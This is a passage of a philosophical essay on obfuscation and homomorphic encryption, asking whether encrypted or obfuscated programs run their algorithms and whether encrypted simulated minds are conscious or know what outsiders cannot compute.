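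None of these constructions is practical yet. Buterin puts the running time of the best-supported ones above the tenth power of the security parameter. With a parameter of 100, that is more than 10^20 steps, and he says a realistic estimate of the running time would exceed the lifetime of the universe. Diamond iO is much faster but still infeasible, and its assumptions have had less testing.

Vitalik Buterin's *Obfuscation (Part III)* (2026) describes a third approach, local mixing. It adds junk gates to a circuit, shuffles the gates, and repeatedly replaces small groups of them with others that compute the same function. No proof connects its security to a known hard problem. Its designers hope to gain confidence in it as cryptographers did with hash functions, by attacking it and fixing the weaknesses they find.

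### The argument from equal programs

Suppose program A answers questions by simulating a reasoner in detail, and program B gives the same answers by a shortcut. If B is smaller, we pad it with idle gates until it is the same size as A. By the definition of indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), no efficient test can distinguish iO(A) from iO(B). This includes tests that run the program on chosen inputs and record every memory cell at every step, since anyone with the program can do this. So no efficient test of the obfuscated program can establish whether it simulates the reasoner.

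B must be the same size as A, which limits what B can be. A lookup table that stores an answer for every possible 100-bit input has 2^100 entries. To compare A with this table, we would have to pad A to the table's size, and the guarantee would then cover the obfuscation of the padded program but not that of the ordinary A. The argument therefore does not show that an obfuscated reasoner is indistinguishable from a giant table. But a table for 10-bit inputs has only 1,024 entries. It may well be smaller than A, in which case it can be padded to A's size and used as B.

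It is an open question whether a shortcut exists for longer inputs. Krumm and Müller's conjecture of computational sourcehood implies that many processes have no shortcut, because anything that reliably predicts such a process must contain a counterpart of its steps. If the conjecture is true and the reasoner is such a process, every program that gives the reasoner's answers also simulates it.

The argument doesn't need a shortcut, though. Suppose one program simulates a reasoner and prints its answer, while another does the same but also simulates a second reasoner and discards the second answer. We pad the first program so that both are the same size. Since they also compute the same function, no efficient test of the obfuscated version can reveal whether the second reasoner is being simulated.

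### Is the difference hidden or absent?

iO alone does not imply that an obfuscated program has a definite function but no definite algorithm. Encryptions of 0 and 1 are also indistinguishable by any efficient test, yet each has a definite plaintext. The definition of iO permits both obfuscators that preserve the difference between A and B and obfuscators that erase it.

Goldwasser and Rothblum discuss an obfuscator that completely removes the difference between A and B. Given any program, it outputs the smallest circuit that computes the same function, choosing the first in alphabetical order if there are several. The search for this circuit would be efficient if P equalled NP, but otherwise it takes far too long. Since A and B compute the same function, they produce the same circuit, which contains no information about which program its owner started from. A machine that runs this circuit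 still runs a definite algorithm, because the circuit has its own gates and trace, but that algorithm may be neither A nor B.

At the other extreme, we can take any iO scheme, attach an encryption of the original source code to its output, and destroy the decryption key. The new scheme is still iO, since nobody can efficiently tell an encryption of A's source from an encryption of B's. Someone with unlimited time could discover which program the owner started from. But the program doesn't use the ciphertext when it runs, so the ciphertext is a record of the program's history and doesn't determine which algorithm the machine is running.

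Goldwasser and Rothblum also prove, under a widely believed assumption, that efficient obfuscators cannot remove such differences in every case. Suppose an efficient obfuscator made the obfuscations of any two equivalent formulas of equal size identical in distribution. Then for any two such formulas, some choice of random bits for each would produce the same obfuscated program. Anyone could check these bits by running the obfuscator twice, so they would be a short proof that the formulas are equivalent. Complexity theorists do not believe that all equivalent formulas have short proofs of equivalence. If they did, the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of classes of problems believed to get harder without end, would collapse to a low level.

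The theorem extends this to obfuscations that are only statistically close. If the polynomial hierarchy does not collapse, any efficient obfuscator leaves some pairs of equivalent programs that an observer with unlimited time could tell apart at least some of the time. Obfuscation hides the difference between those programs but does not remove it. The theorem does not establish whether a given A and B are such a pair.

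### Does the obfuscator's randomness give a simple map?

In Garg and colleagues' design, a simple map takes the obfuscated program's trace to A's trace. The obfuscator's random bits determine both FHE keys. The map has the first key built in and uses it to decrypt the universal circuit's state at each step, which gives the state of A. This map is as short and fast as the one for an ordinary FHE evaluator, and it works for every input.

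Because x is unencrypted, there is also an easy map to the trace of B. For the program that adds up numbers, we can read n from memory and compute n(n + 1). The same trick let Krumm and Müller's clock simulate everything, and a time limit does not exclude it here, because B takes only two steps. We can exclude it with interventions. If the machine ran B, changing the intermediate value from 30 to 40 would make it print 20. But the machine has no separate value to change, since the 30 exists only in the map's calculation.

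Interventions are less straightforward for A too. With an FHE evaluator, we can replace one encrypted bit with another, and the run continues correctly from the new state to the end. In the obfuscated program, the universal circuit also continues correctly, but the altered result has no valid proof, so the small program doesn't decrypt it. The obfuscated program therefore fails any criterion for running A that requires interventions to affect the final output as they would in A. Such a criterion seems too strict, because some ordinary computers stop when they detect a changed memory bit, and we still say that they were running their programs.

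The security proof for this design passes through a series of programs that fit the question even less neatly.

| Published program | First ciphertext contains | Second ciphertext contains | Key in the small program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A | First |
| 2 | A | B | First |
| 3 | A | B | Second |
| 4 | B | B | Second |
| 5 | B | B | First |

Program 1 is the obfuscation of A and program 5 is the obfuscation of B. Programs 1 and 2 differ only in the contents of one ciphertext, as do programs 3 and 4. The small program does not contain that ciphertext's key, so semantic security hides the difference. Programs 2 and 3 differ only in the key inside the small program, as do programs 4 and 5. A and B always give the same answer, so the small program gives the same output with either key, and the weaker obfuscator hides which key it contains. No efficient test can distinguish any two neighbouring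 programs, so none can distinguish program 1 from program 5.

A machine that executes program 2 or program 3 runs A under one key and B under the other. Both runs pass the decryption test, but only one produces the printed answer. So the user cannot efficiently find out whether the machine is running A, B or both, but someone who has the obfuscator's random bits can.

Local mixing may leave no such map. A single swap preserves the values on all the wires outside the swapped group of gates, so most of A's intermediate values are still there. After many overlapping swaps, the wires may no longer carry any of them. Someone who knew the obfuscator's random bits, which determine which groups it swapped and in what order, could undo the swaps and recover A's circuit, but this would reconstruct the program without locating its states in the machine. If the only way to get A's trace is to recompute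 it from the input, the mapping itself performs A's computation, and we have no more reason to say that the machine runs A than that it runs B.

### A program that could choose to reveal itself

With FHE, the ciphertexts look random whatever the encrypted program does, so a person simulated inside it could not send out a readable message. In 2022, a commenter on Aaronson's blog post *On black holes, holography, the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis, fully homomorphic encryption* asked whether a modified scheme could keep the program unreadable until the simulated person chose to make it fully readable. Aaronson replied that this sounded like a job for obfuscation, since some outputs have to be readable.

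Aaronson described the request as a function g. Let f(x) be what the simulated person says when given input x. If f(x) begins with "LET ME OUT!", g(x) is the complete, readable history of the computation. Otherwise, g(x) is random garbage. The reader wanted a black-box obfuscation of g, so that someone with the program would learn nothing until the person asked to be let out.

Aaronson thought the impossibility proof was an obstacle. If the person can do anything like universal computation on x before deciding, we should be able to build the programs from the proof into the person's decisions. He only sketched this, but it might work as follows. Suppose the person has memorised two secret strings, α and β, and asks to be let out in two cases. In the first, the person receives α and includes β in the request. In the second, the person receives a program that responds to α with a request that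 includes β.

People who can only send messages will never guess α or write such a program. But someone who has the obfuscated program can give it a copy of itself. The person inside runs the copy on α, finds β in the result and asks to be let out, which makes the whole computation readable. Having the code therefore reveals something that no feasible series of messages could. Aaronson concluded that black-box security is possible only in special cases that fall short of universal computation.

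The alternative is iO, and the protection it gives depends on what the person would say. If no input would ever lead the person to ask to be let out, and the program prints 0 instead of garbage, then it computes the same function as a program of equal size that prints 0 and does nothing else. No efficient observer can then tell from the obfuscated code that it contains a person. If some input would produce the request, whoever finds that input can read everything, and iO does not guarantee that the obfuscated code won't help someone find it.

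## Does it matter where the decryption key is, or whether it exists?

An FHE evaluator works without a readable copy of the secret key, so it goes through the same states wherever the key is. But if the key is permanently lost, nobody can ever read the machine's answer, and one might conclude that it runs nothing. Most of the writing on this puzzle is about consciousness, so we start with the argument there and then apply it to implementation.

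### A key in another galaxy

In *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, Aaronson (2014) describes a thought experiment by his former student Andy Drucker. Someone simulates your brain under FHE and hides the only copy of the key in another galaxy. To everyone in our galaxy, the computer appears only to turn random strings into other random strings. The question is whether it still produces your consciousness.

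Aaronson does not answer directly. He explores a condition that would settle this puzzle and several others, but does not claim that it is correct. Besides doing the right kind of computation, a conscious system would have to keep irreversibly amplifying microscopic fluctuations into lasting large-scale records. An ordinary computer gives off heat irreversibly, but its computing does not depend on the microscopic details. An engineer could read its voltages without damaging it, copy them to a second machine and predict everything the first will do. Aaronson calls this a "clean digital abstraction layer" and considers it an open question whether brains have one.

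By this condition, a simulation on an ordinary computer is not conscious, whether or not it is encrypted. The key makes no difference, because the engineer can copy and predict ciphertexts without it.

A simulation altered to meet the condition would have to take in microscopic fluctuations, which arrive unencrypted. Aaronson says that this inevitably leaks information, so the thought experiment might no longer work. The leak would be limited, because the machine could encrypt each fluctuation with the public key on arrival, and an observer would then learn the random inputs but not the state of the brain. A bigger obstacle is that FHE needs exact arithmetic. If fluctuations disturbed the calculation itself, the ciphertexts would soon decrypt to garbage. If they entered only as inputs, Aaronson would treat them as part of the machine's surroundings, like the output of a random number generator.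 The evaluator fails the condition in both cases.

Readers of the talk worried that the condition makes consciousness depend on distant objects. One imagined a quantum computer whose escaping photons travel towards a mirror. The whole computation can still be undone only if the mirror returns them. Aaronson replied that a system set up so that someone could undo it is probably not conscious, even if nobody does.

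Another reader, Shmi Nux, joked about the owner of an encrypted universe who loses its key. In the joke, the owner can no longer run the universe backwards, so its inhabitants become conscious, and the owner may be responsible for billions of deaths. Under FHE, however, losing the key does not prevent rewinding, because anyone can save the ciphertexts and restart from them later.

Jason Resch turned the same puzzle into a dilemma in 2017. If the encrypted brain is conscious, we have to explain how it accesses its own mental states without the key. If it is not, it acts like a person but experiences nothing, at least until someone decrypts it. The first half is easier to answer, because people have thoughts without being able to decode their own neurons, and the encrypted program uses its states by passing them through gates, as the plain program does.

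### From a key on the desk to no key at all

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (2025) argues that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no key exists. Steps 5 to 9 of the argument are relevant here.

Step 5 is that a digital computer can be conscious, for instance if it runs an accurate simulation of a brain. Taylor cites an argument by Chalmers in which surgeons gradually replace a brain with a simulation that behaves identically. If the simulation were not conscious, the person's experience would have to fade or suddenly vanish while their behaviour stayed the same, and Taylor finds both implausible. People reject this step if they think brains do something no computer can, or that only certain materials, such as living tissue, can be conscious.

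Step 6 is that some form of FHE is secure against every computer that physics allows. The next three steps would work just as well with a weak cipher. Security matters for Taylor's later argument that such a mind knows things nobody outside could efficiently compute from the physical state of the world.

In step 7, the key is on the desk beside the computer. Taylor compares encryption to a virtual machine, a program that imitates one computer on another. If we accept that a simulated brain can be conscious, we already accept some layers of this kind. A company might employ simulated people and encrypt them while they work, hoping to get the work done without anyone experiencing it. The decrypted results might include papers about consciousness, or a complete record of the simulated brain's states. Taylor doubts that the company could get all this without any consciousness occurring during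 the computation. Someone who disagrees has to accept that a simulated brain can be conscious but deny that an encrypted simulation can be, a position Taylor calls "picky quasi-functionalism".

Step 8 moves the key one centimetre further away. If this changes nothing, we can repeat it almost a billion billion times, until the key is a light year away. Anyone who thinks the distance matters must say either that consciousness stops at a particular centimetre, and perhaps returns when the key moves back, or that it fades with distance without affecting behaviour. Taylor also imagines running the whole computation while the key is away, then bringing the key back and decrypting the result. If the key's distance had prevented consciousness, we would again have the results of conscious work even though nothing conscious had produced them.

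In step 9, someone destroys the distant key. If this changed the encrypted mind and its behaviour, it would send a signal faster than light. If it changed the mind without affecting its behaviour, consciousness would not affect what the mind does or says about itself, which Taylor also finds hard to accept. The alternative is that consciousness depends on the state of the world as a whole, not just on what is happening in and around the machine.

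### Results and the work behind them

The principle that a result requires the work is convincing as a claim about computing. Decryption takes no more effort after a long run than after a short one, so the evaluator must have done the program's work, and its decrypted intermediate states show that it did not take a shortcut.

The principle is less convincing when applied to consciousness. Aaronson expects a simulated brain to talk about its consciousness as eloquently as the original, but suspects that if we could copy it and predict its every word, we would come to think it no more conscious than a book. On that view, the company's workers are not conscious, encrypted or not, even though they produce papers about consciousness. The company example therefore persuades only people who already accept that digital computers can be conscious.

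### Is this a heap argument?

Moving the key by centimetres resembles the paradox of the heap. If removing one grain from a heap of sand always leaves a heap, then by repetition a single grain is a heap. That conclusion is false because being a heap depends on the number of grains, and each step removes one. If consciousness depended on how close the key is, the argument from Taylor's small moves would fail in the same way. It would fail even if no particular centimetre could make the difference, since no particular grain does either.

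The argument also works if we move the key a light year away in one trip instead of in small steps. The evaluator goes through the same states as before, and when we bring the key back, it still decrypts the result. Anyone who thinks distance matters therefore has to explain why, given that the key takes no part in the run.

Another thought experiment illustrates how small changes can still remove something important. *An ethical puzzle about brain emulation* begins with inflicting pain on a person, then replaces the person with a simulation that a computer runs repeatedly. Next, the computer stores every state of the simulation on disk, then just loads them into memory in order. The last two versions encrypt the stored states, the first with an ordinary cipher whose key is lost and the second with a one-time pad.

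Two of these changes matter for implementation. When the computer only loads stored states, no state produces the next, so altering one doesn't change the others. With a one-time pad, the stored data is equally consistent with every other sequence of states of the same length. Moving or destroying an FHE key has neither effect. The evaluator still computes each state from the one before, and altering a ciphertext still affects later states as the algorithm specifies.

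### Destroying the key

Distant events can end a computation. In the earlier example of the counter split between two devices, destroying device B a light year away ends the joint count at once, while device A carries on as before. This sends no signal, since nobody near device A can notice the difference. But device B held half of the counter's state and updated it at every step, whereas an FHE key does nothing during the run. If someone alters the stored key, the ciphertexts and the bits they encrypt stay the same, and we only lose our means of reading them.

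It is also hard to say when a key has stopped existing. The encrypted counter's key is the number 1001, and the same digits appear on a shop receipt for 10.01. A realistic key will not appear by chance like this, but the public key still determines how every ciphertext decrypts, even after the last readable copy of the secret key is gone.

Someone might still recover the key by brute force, though trying 2^128 possibilities at a billion billion guesses per second would take about ten trillion years. Taylor thinks that even if the searcher then decrypted a log of the run, the search would not have made the old run conscious, because guessing keys is nothing like the original computation. The search also takes just as long for a run of ten steps as for a run of ten billion, which supports Taylor's view. It can succeed without using the run at all, and a lucky first guess would make it unnecessary.

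A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *[LINK] Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?* makes a similar point with a story. Two employees, Bob and Debra, each have an encrypted simulated worker and carry its key. The workers have the same design, and each has five minutes to work out whether it is conscious. Bob and Debra take their keys to the bathroom for four of those minutes. Afterwards, Debra's key decrypts a convincing proof, but Bob's key got wet and no longer works. They conclude that Bob's worker has lost the ability to prove it is conscious, but not consciousness itself. Bob adds that he cannot be sure it was ever conscious, since a bug might have made it do something unrelated. Losing the key leaves him with less evidence about what his machine ran, but doesn't change what it ran.

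### The key's history

A criterion could instead depend on the past, so that the evaluator runs an algorithm only if somebody once made a key and used it to encrypt that algorithm's input. Destroying the key cannot change this history, so the criterion gives the same answer as Taylor about lost keys but a different answer about ciphertexts that arose by chance.

Wegloop and Vach consider the idea that a ciphertext's history affects the experience it produces. They object that a random number generator could have produced the same ciphertext, and that we could not tell which of its possible histories would lead to the intended experience. Taylor objects that the distant past can affect a mind only through the traces it has left in the recent past and the present. In ordinary FHE, we do not need the history to determine the plaintext, because the public key fixes it. The history could settle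 what the stored states under a one-time pad represent, but in that case the computer only loads files.

In a reply to a reader, Aaronson suggests that the fluctuations in his condition must also be left over from the very early universe. This excludes Boltzmann brains, which form by pure chance in the far future. It would also exclude an encrypted brain that formed by chance, but the encryption would not be the reason.

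A random list of numbers is very unlikely to be an encrypted mind, even though every whole number decrypts to some bit under the key 1001. A usable ciphertext needs low noise, and only about one number in a hundred leaves a remainder below 10 when divided by 1001. The probability that a million random numbers all do so is about 1 in 10^2,000,000, and the resulting bits would still have to describe a mind. For a long run, the machine would also need encrypted bits of the key for bootstrapping. Another commenter in the LessWrong discussion notes that if a run could continue indefinitely without those bits, every possible key might decrypt it to a different valid history.

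If all this did come about by chance, the machine would respond to every intervention the same way as a machine whose owner had made a key. Similarly, if a chess program appeared in a computer's memory by chance, the computer could play chess, and it would be strange to deny that it was running the program. It would be just as strange to deny that the encrypted machine was running the underlying algorithm.

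### Leaving consciousness out

In a comment on Taylor's post, Adele Lopez proposes leaving consciousness out and considering a simulated robot that senses its simulated surroundings and reasons about them. The claim that a digital computer can run the robot's program is then trivial. The claim about a key on the desk becomes easier to accept, because someone who thinks only living tissue can feel pain can still agree that the encrypted robot's program is running. The argument that distance makes no difference applies unchanged.

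The step about destroying the key loses some of its support. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies, however far away he is, although nothing in her body changes. Being a widow is a relation to someone else, so no signal has to reach her. Having a headache does not seem to be such a relation, but implementing an algorithm might be. If a criterion for implementation requires that someone be able to find the mapping efficiently from what exists in the world, an encrypted run meets it while a readable key survives and fails it once the last copy is destroyed. Taylor's appeal to the speed of light does not refute this criterion.

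The criterion has strange results, though. A run would stop counting as an implementation of the algorithm if the key were destroyed and count as one again if someone later guessed it, even though the machine's response to every possible intervention would stay the same.

A commenter on *The Cacophony Hypothesis* judges a simulation by whether certain mathematical proofs about it exist, even if nobody at hand can write them. By that standard, a simulation under homomorphic encryption is valid even for people who cannot read it. The decryption map also exists even if nobody at hand can write it down, so losing the key should affect what we can learn from the machine but not what it does.

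## Can someone inside the encryption know what nobody outside can compute?

In 2022, Aaronson described a thought experiment that he credits to the physicist Daniel Gottesman. Alice has some encrypted emails and the public key, but not the secret key. She uploads her brain to a computer as a program and encrypts the program with the same public key. The computer then runs the encrypted Alice on the encrypted emails. If running the encrypted program counts as running the original, the simulated Alice now knows what the emails say, although nobody outside the encryption can work it out in a reasonable time without the secret key.

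### How Alice reads an email

In the whole-number scheme with the key 1001, suppose an email consists of a single bit with the ciphertext 7012. Alice does not know the key, but she can use the public key to encrypt an empty memory cell, a 0, as 9015. To read the email, her program XORs it into the empty cell, so the evaluator adds the two numbers and gets 16027. Dividing this by 1001 leaves a remainder of 11, which is odd, so the cell now holds a 1, as the email does. People outside see only 16027 in the cell, but everything the program later does with that cell depends on the email's bit.

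This works only because Alice and the emails share a key and the encryption is homomorphic. Aaronson notes that with an ordinary cipher, the encrypted program and the encrypted emails would not interact. A scheme that left all the computing to whoever decrypts would not work either, because Alice would not read anything until decryption.

Encrypting Alice takes time proportional to the length of her program. The time to run her is the number of gates in the plain simulation multiplied by the time to evaluate one encrypted gate, which is polynomial in the security parameter. Suppose the time per gate grows with the cube of the parameter. Doubling the parameter from 128 to 256 then makes the run eight times slower, but the best known attack 2^128 times slower. Alice can therefore be encrypted under a scheme that she cannot feasibly break.

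Bootstrapping would let the encrypted Alice learn even the secret key. An evaluator that bootstraps with a single key holds every bit of the secret key in encrypted form. If it gives these ciphertexts to Alice as input, she reads the number 1001. She can check this against 12018, which the owner has published as an encryption of 0. Dividing 12018 by 1001 leaves a remainder of 6, which is small and even, as expected for an encryption of 0.

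Alice cannot tell anyone outside what she knows, because all her messages leave the program as ciphertexts. If she could get a signal out some other way, an attacker could encrypt a cooperative Alice, run her on a stolen ciphertext and watch for her signal, which would break the encryption scheme. Someone could restart Alice unencrypted from the original scan, but she would not remember the emails.

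Being inside only gives her access to information that somebody has already encrypted under that key. It does not make her better at hard problems in general. Factoring a 1,000-digit number would take her as many steps as it would outside, and each step would be slower.

### A thesis about physics and computers

Gottesman was responding to a scenario about black holes by the physicist Leonard Susskind that seemed to threaten a widely held thesis about computing. The Church-Turing thesis is that a Turing machine can compute anything a physical system can. The extended thesis adds that the machine can do so efficiently whenever the physical system does. According to *The Quantum-Extended Church-Turing Thesis in Quantum Field Theory* (2023), the extended thesis held until Shor's algorithm, which lets quantum computers factor large numbers exponentially faster than the best known method for ordinary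 computers. Theorists then replaced the Turing machine with a quantum computer to form the Quantum Extended Church-Turing Thesis (QECTT), which holds that a quantum computer can efficiently simulate all of physics.

If the thesis is true and the emails' encryption resists quantum computers, no physical process should efficiently reveal the emails to someone without the key. The simulated Alice seems to be a counterexample.

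*Horizons Protect Church-Turing* (Susskind, 2020) relies on AdS/CFT, a conjectured equivalence between two theories. One theory describes a universe with gravity, whose space is curved in a way ours is not. The other describes the boundary of that universe, which has one dimension fewer and no gravity. Each state of the interior corresponds to a state of the boundary, and physicists call the translation between them a dictionary. The translation seems to be efficient for anything outside a black hole. The boundary state also contains information about what lies behind a black hole's horizon, but it is so thoroughly scrambled that even a quantum computer would probably need exponential time to extract it.

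Susskind's example concerns the complexity of the boundary state, which is the smallest number of gates that could prepare it from a simple starting state. Suppose Alice wants to know whether this complexity is rising or falling. In general, she can do no better than try one circuit after another, and the number of circuits grows exponentially with the number of gates. But Susskind argues that an abnormal change in complexity appears behind the horizon as a shock wave. If Alice jumps into the black hole, she can detect it almost at once.

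Susskind concluded that the thesis is false as usually stated. He proposed limiting it to systems that can still communicate with the boundary, which excludes anyone who has crossed the horizon. The limited thesis also predicts that nobody can efficiently get Alice's answer back out.

### From black holes to emails

Aaronson at first thought that Alice would jump into a real black hole, but later understood the scenario differently. The state she has to analyse describes a hypothetical universe that does not contain her. To look inside its black hole, she has to upload herself to a quantum computer that simulates the boundary, and add her upload to the simulated state. The simulated Alice then falls in and sees what is there. The computer could bring her back by running in reverse, but would also erase her memory of the answer. Aaronson says that Susskind agreed with the essentials of this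 account.

| | Encrypted emails | Simulated black hole |
|---|---|---|
| What Alice starts with | Ciphertexts and the public key | Copies of the boundary state |
| How she enters | She encrypts her upload | She adds her upload to the boundary state |
| What she learns | What the emails say | What lies behind the horizon |
| Getting the answer out | Takes exponential time, as far as anyone knows | Probably takes exponential time |
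| A secret that makes this easy | The secret key | None known |

The emails need only an ordinary computer and existing cryptography. Few people would say the emails refute a thesis about physics, because no new physical effect solves the hard problem. Aaronson therefore treats Gottesman's scenario as a reductio ad absurdum, arguing that if the emails do not refute the thesis, neither does the simulated black hole. In both cases, a quantum computer can efficiently compute everything that happens outside. Susskind replied that he agreed with Gottesman that the thesis survives if it is formulated correctly.

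The two cases do differ in the last row of the table, as Aaronson acknowledged. One reader suggested that a list of the shock waves sent into the black hole might serve as a key. Someone with that list could run the state backwards, but would recover only the starting state, not what Alice saw. The reductio does not depend on this difference, because Alice has no key in either case.

A separate question is whether a real black hole could help someone who fell into it. Aaronson guesses that a quantum computer could efficiently simulate the person's experiences, but considers the question open. *Constraints on physical computers in holographic spacetimes* (Kubicki, May and Pérez-Garcia, 2023) points out that simulating the boundary may not be an efficient way to do this, even if it reproduces any computation in the interior, because reading the interior's result from the simulated boundary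 could be exponentially hard. The paper also argues that some computations on n quantum bits are impossible inside a black hole whose entropy is less than about 2ⁿ, even when the computer there has a complete description of the task.

### Who has to see the answer?

The physicist Matt Leifer asked what would happen if everybody who wanted to know the answer joined Alice inside the encryption, where she could tell them. This challenges Susskind's limited thesis, because it is no longer clear why the people outside should be the ones who matter. Aaronson thought the answer to Leifer's question might depend on whether there is any consciousness inside the encryption.

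Gottesman replied that the thesis would still hold even then. The hard problem is decrypting the message, which is normally the same as learning what it says, but here they differ. He added that cryptographers quite often discover that a definition of security doesn't mean exactly what they had thought, and that this case probably doesn't matter in practice.

We can test Gottesman's distinction on the one-bit email. Suppose the people inside also want to see the ciphertext, so the evaluator encrypts the digits of 7012 and passes them in as a second input. The people inside now have both the number 7012 and the bit it encrypts. They have the bit because the evaluator also fed the ciphertext directly into their program, not because they decrypted the number. With only the digits, they would have been as unable to decrypt the message as anyone outside. Alice and her friends have moved to where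 they can read the message, but nobody has solved the problem of decrypting it.

Itai Bar-Natan tried to remove the simulation from the black-hole scenario. If someone could build a real black hole in the state Alice has to analyse, she could jump in without uploading herself. To defend the thesis, we would have to say that observers inside real black holes do not count. Bar-Natan found this awkward, because the expansion of the universe puts some distant regions behind a similar horizon, and we do not usually think people stop existing when they cross it.

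Aaronson objected that Alice would have to create a whole universe, since the state describes the boundary of an entire spacetime. Bar-Natan answered that the region around the black hole would be enough, and proposed a way to build it:

1. Simulate the state backwards in time, with a sealed screen around the black hole that lets information through only one channel.
2. Continue until the simulated black hole has evaporated, and store everything that comes out of the channel.
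3. Build a real screen around empty space and feed the stored information in, in reverse order, until a real black hole forms in the required state.

He did not know whether such a screen is physically possible. If it is, this version would be a more serious challenge to the thesis than Gottesman's. The email case has no equivalent, because making an unencrypted copy of the Alice who has read the emails would require decrypting her.

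Aaronson thinks a problem does not count as solved just because some observer sees the answer, since hard problems would then be far too easy to solve. For example, a quantum computer could create a superposition of every candidate solution to a puzzle, along with a simulated observer who sees a solution only in the branches where the candidate is correct. That observer sees a solution, but the person who asked for it almost certainly does not. Aaronson therefore requires that the person who posed the problem see the answer, and it is debatable whether the encrypted Alice is that person. Vanessa Kosoy, arguing from infra-Bayesian physicalism, denies that the encrypted Alice experiences anything.

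A reader, Zeb, gave a reason to doubt that Alice survives the move. Zeb could accept becoming an ordinary simulation one neuron at a time, but an encrypted neuron could no longer communicate with the unencrypted ones. Aaronson suggested keeping the secret key during the replacement and throwing it away before reading the emails. Zeb pointed out that anyone with the key can just decrypt the emails. Gottesman's Alice never has the key, so she has to enter the encrypted simulation all at once.

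None of this contradicts the thesis if the thesis is about simulating physical systems, because the evaluator is an ordinary computer and a quantum computer can run the same program at about the same speed. The encrypted Alice is a counterexample only if the thesis also limits what any observer can come to know.

### Taylor's three options

In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Taylor argues that an encrypted mind is probably conscious even if no key exists, then draws a larger conclusion from such minds. The steps to that conclusion mainly concern beliefs, so they also apply to an encrypted robot that has beliefs but no feelings.

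Let P be the set of possible physical states of the universe, and M the set of possible mental states of everyone in it. Let R be the set of possible states of reality as a whole. These may include facts that physics leaves out, such as whether our universe is a simulation. For each state of reality, a function f gives the physical state and a function g gives the mental state. Taylor assumes that each physical state goes with exactly one mental state. There is then also a function h that takes physical states directly to mental states, so that

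h(f(r)) = g(r)

for every state of reality r. Taylor does not assume that any of these functions is efficient to compute.

In step 10, Taylor argues that h cannot be efficient if an encrypted mind has beliefs. A being that knew the present state of every particle and had a quantum computer would break the encryption if it could efficiently work out what the encrypted mind believes. But the encrypted mind has those beliefs, and it may even know the secret key or the solution to a hard mathematical problem. Taylor concludes that mind exceeds physics "epistemically", meaning that someone knows something that nobody could efficiently work out from the physical facts.

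The question in step 11 is whether g is efficient, given that h is not. That is, could a being that knew everything about reality, not only the physical facts, efficiently work out what everyone believes? The answer may depend on the available computing power. Physics apparently allows quantum computers, but whatever underlies physics might be able to compute more. This leaves three options.

| Option | Is g efficient with the computing power of physics? | Is g efficient with the computing power of reality? |
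|---|---|---|
| A: mind exceeds reality | No | No |
| B: reality computes more than physics | No | Yes |
| C: reality holds more information than physics | Yes | Yes |

Under option A, even someone with complete knowledge of reality and all its computing power could not efficiently work out the encrypted mind's beliefs. Taylor finds this unsatisfactory because the mind's experiences would seem to require an enormous extra computation, which could not take place anywhere in reality.

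Taylor illustrates option B with Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change according to simple rules. Creatures in a Game of Life universe might encrypt their messages with RSA. We could simulate their universe and decrypt the messages with a quantum computer, which their universe does not support. Something outside our universe might similarly decrypt what we cannot. Taylor asks why, in that case, we find ourselves in a universe with less computing power than reality offers.

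Option C requires reality to contain facts that physics omits. Reality might include a record of higher-level patterns as well as the particles that make them up, and the encrypted mind's beliefs would be easy to read from that record. Taylor offers a loose analogy with HashLife, a fast program for running the Game of Life that stores large patterns of cells as units. The particles would still determine the beliefs, but a description of the particles alone would leave out the information that makes the beliefs easy to find.

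Taylor finds option A the least intuitive and accepts that B or C is probably true. Either would mean that strict physicalism, the view that reality consists only of what physics describes, is false.

### Can physics settle a fact that is hard to compute?

One reader objected that the argument confuses determining a fact with making it efficient to compute. The exact state of the air and the light determines how a rainbow looks to an observer. Even a being that knew this state completely might have no efficient way to compute how the rainbow looks, yet nobody concludes that rainbows exceed physics.

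The objection fits the usual definition of supervenience, the relation in which one kind of fact depends on another. *Mental Causation, Autonomy and Action Theory* quotes the philosopher Jaegwon Kim's version, in which anything with a mental property has it because of a physical property that "necessitates" it. Kim's definition does not require anyone to be able to work out the mental property from the physical one, efficiently or otherwise.

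Taylor doubted that a rainbow's appearance is hard to compute, since nothing in the air is encrypted. This seems right, because we can trace the light to the eye and simulate what follows, and the computation needed grows only moderately with the size of the system. But Taylor accepted that if the appearance were hard to compute, it would raise the same problem as the encrypted mind. The three options would then apply to appearances in general.

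A printed ciphertext illustrates the reader's point better than a rainbow does. Suppose a sheet of paper has a ciphertext and its public key printed on it. If decryption never makes mistakes, the two together determine the plaintext, but no efficient procedure is known for finding it. The existence of a plaintext that we can't feasibly compute is not evidence that reality contains more than the ink and paper.

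Taylor has an answer to such cases, because the argument requires a fact to be both hard to compute from the physical state and observable by someone. For instance, let n be the number of atoms in a table. The state of the table determines the nth digit of Chaitin's omega, a number whose digits no program can compute in full, but nobody has ever observed that digit. The encrypted Alice, by contrast, knows what her emails say. Taylor grants that not every real fact needs to be efficient to compute, but thinks beliefs are different because the agent that has them can access them directly.

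But Alice can access her beliefs without anyone computing h. When she read the one-bit email, the evaluator did one addition and never divided by 1001. Her later thoughts about the email also consist of additions and multiplications of ciphertexts. The run contains all the work that produces her beliefs, and this work is efficient. Exponential work is needed only to turn 16027 back into a 1 without the key. So no missing computation has to happen somewhere else.

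Efficiency also depends partly on how we write the answer down. If we may describe Alice's belief by giving its ciphertexts and the public key, h only has to copy out part of the physical state. Computing h becomes hard when we ask for the belief in plain English. Some difficulty remains whatever notation we use, because nobody outside can efficiently find out whether two encrypted people believe the same thing. But this is a difficulty for someone trying to compare the two beliefs, and the people who hold them do not have to compare them.

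### Is the first option harmless?

In a comment on Taylor's post, J Bostock calls option A the most intuitive of the three. Bostock sees no reason why a being that knows the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently. Taylor replies that the being in option A knows all of reality, not only physics. This makes option A a stronger claim, unless reality contains nothing beyond physics. In that case, option A follows from the security of the encryption and means only that some real facts are hard to find.

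Bostock also suggested that the contents might not be so hard to extract, since encryption only maps one set of states to another. An observer who can find a causal model of a brain in its ordinary states might find the same model in the encrypted ones. Semantic security rules this out for any efficient observer without the key. Someone studying an ordinary brain could watch its senses and muscles and notice when it returned to a similar state. In the encrypted run, the inputs, outputs and repeated states all look like noise.

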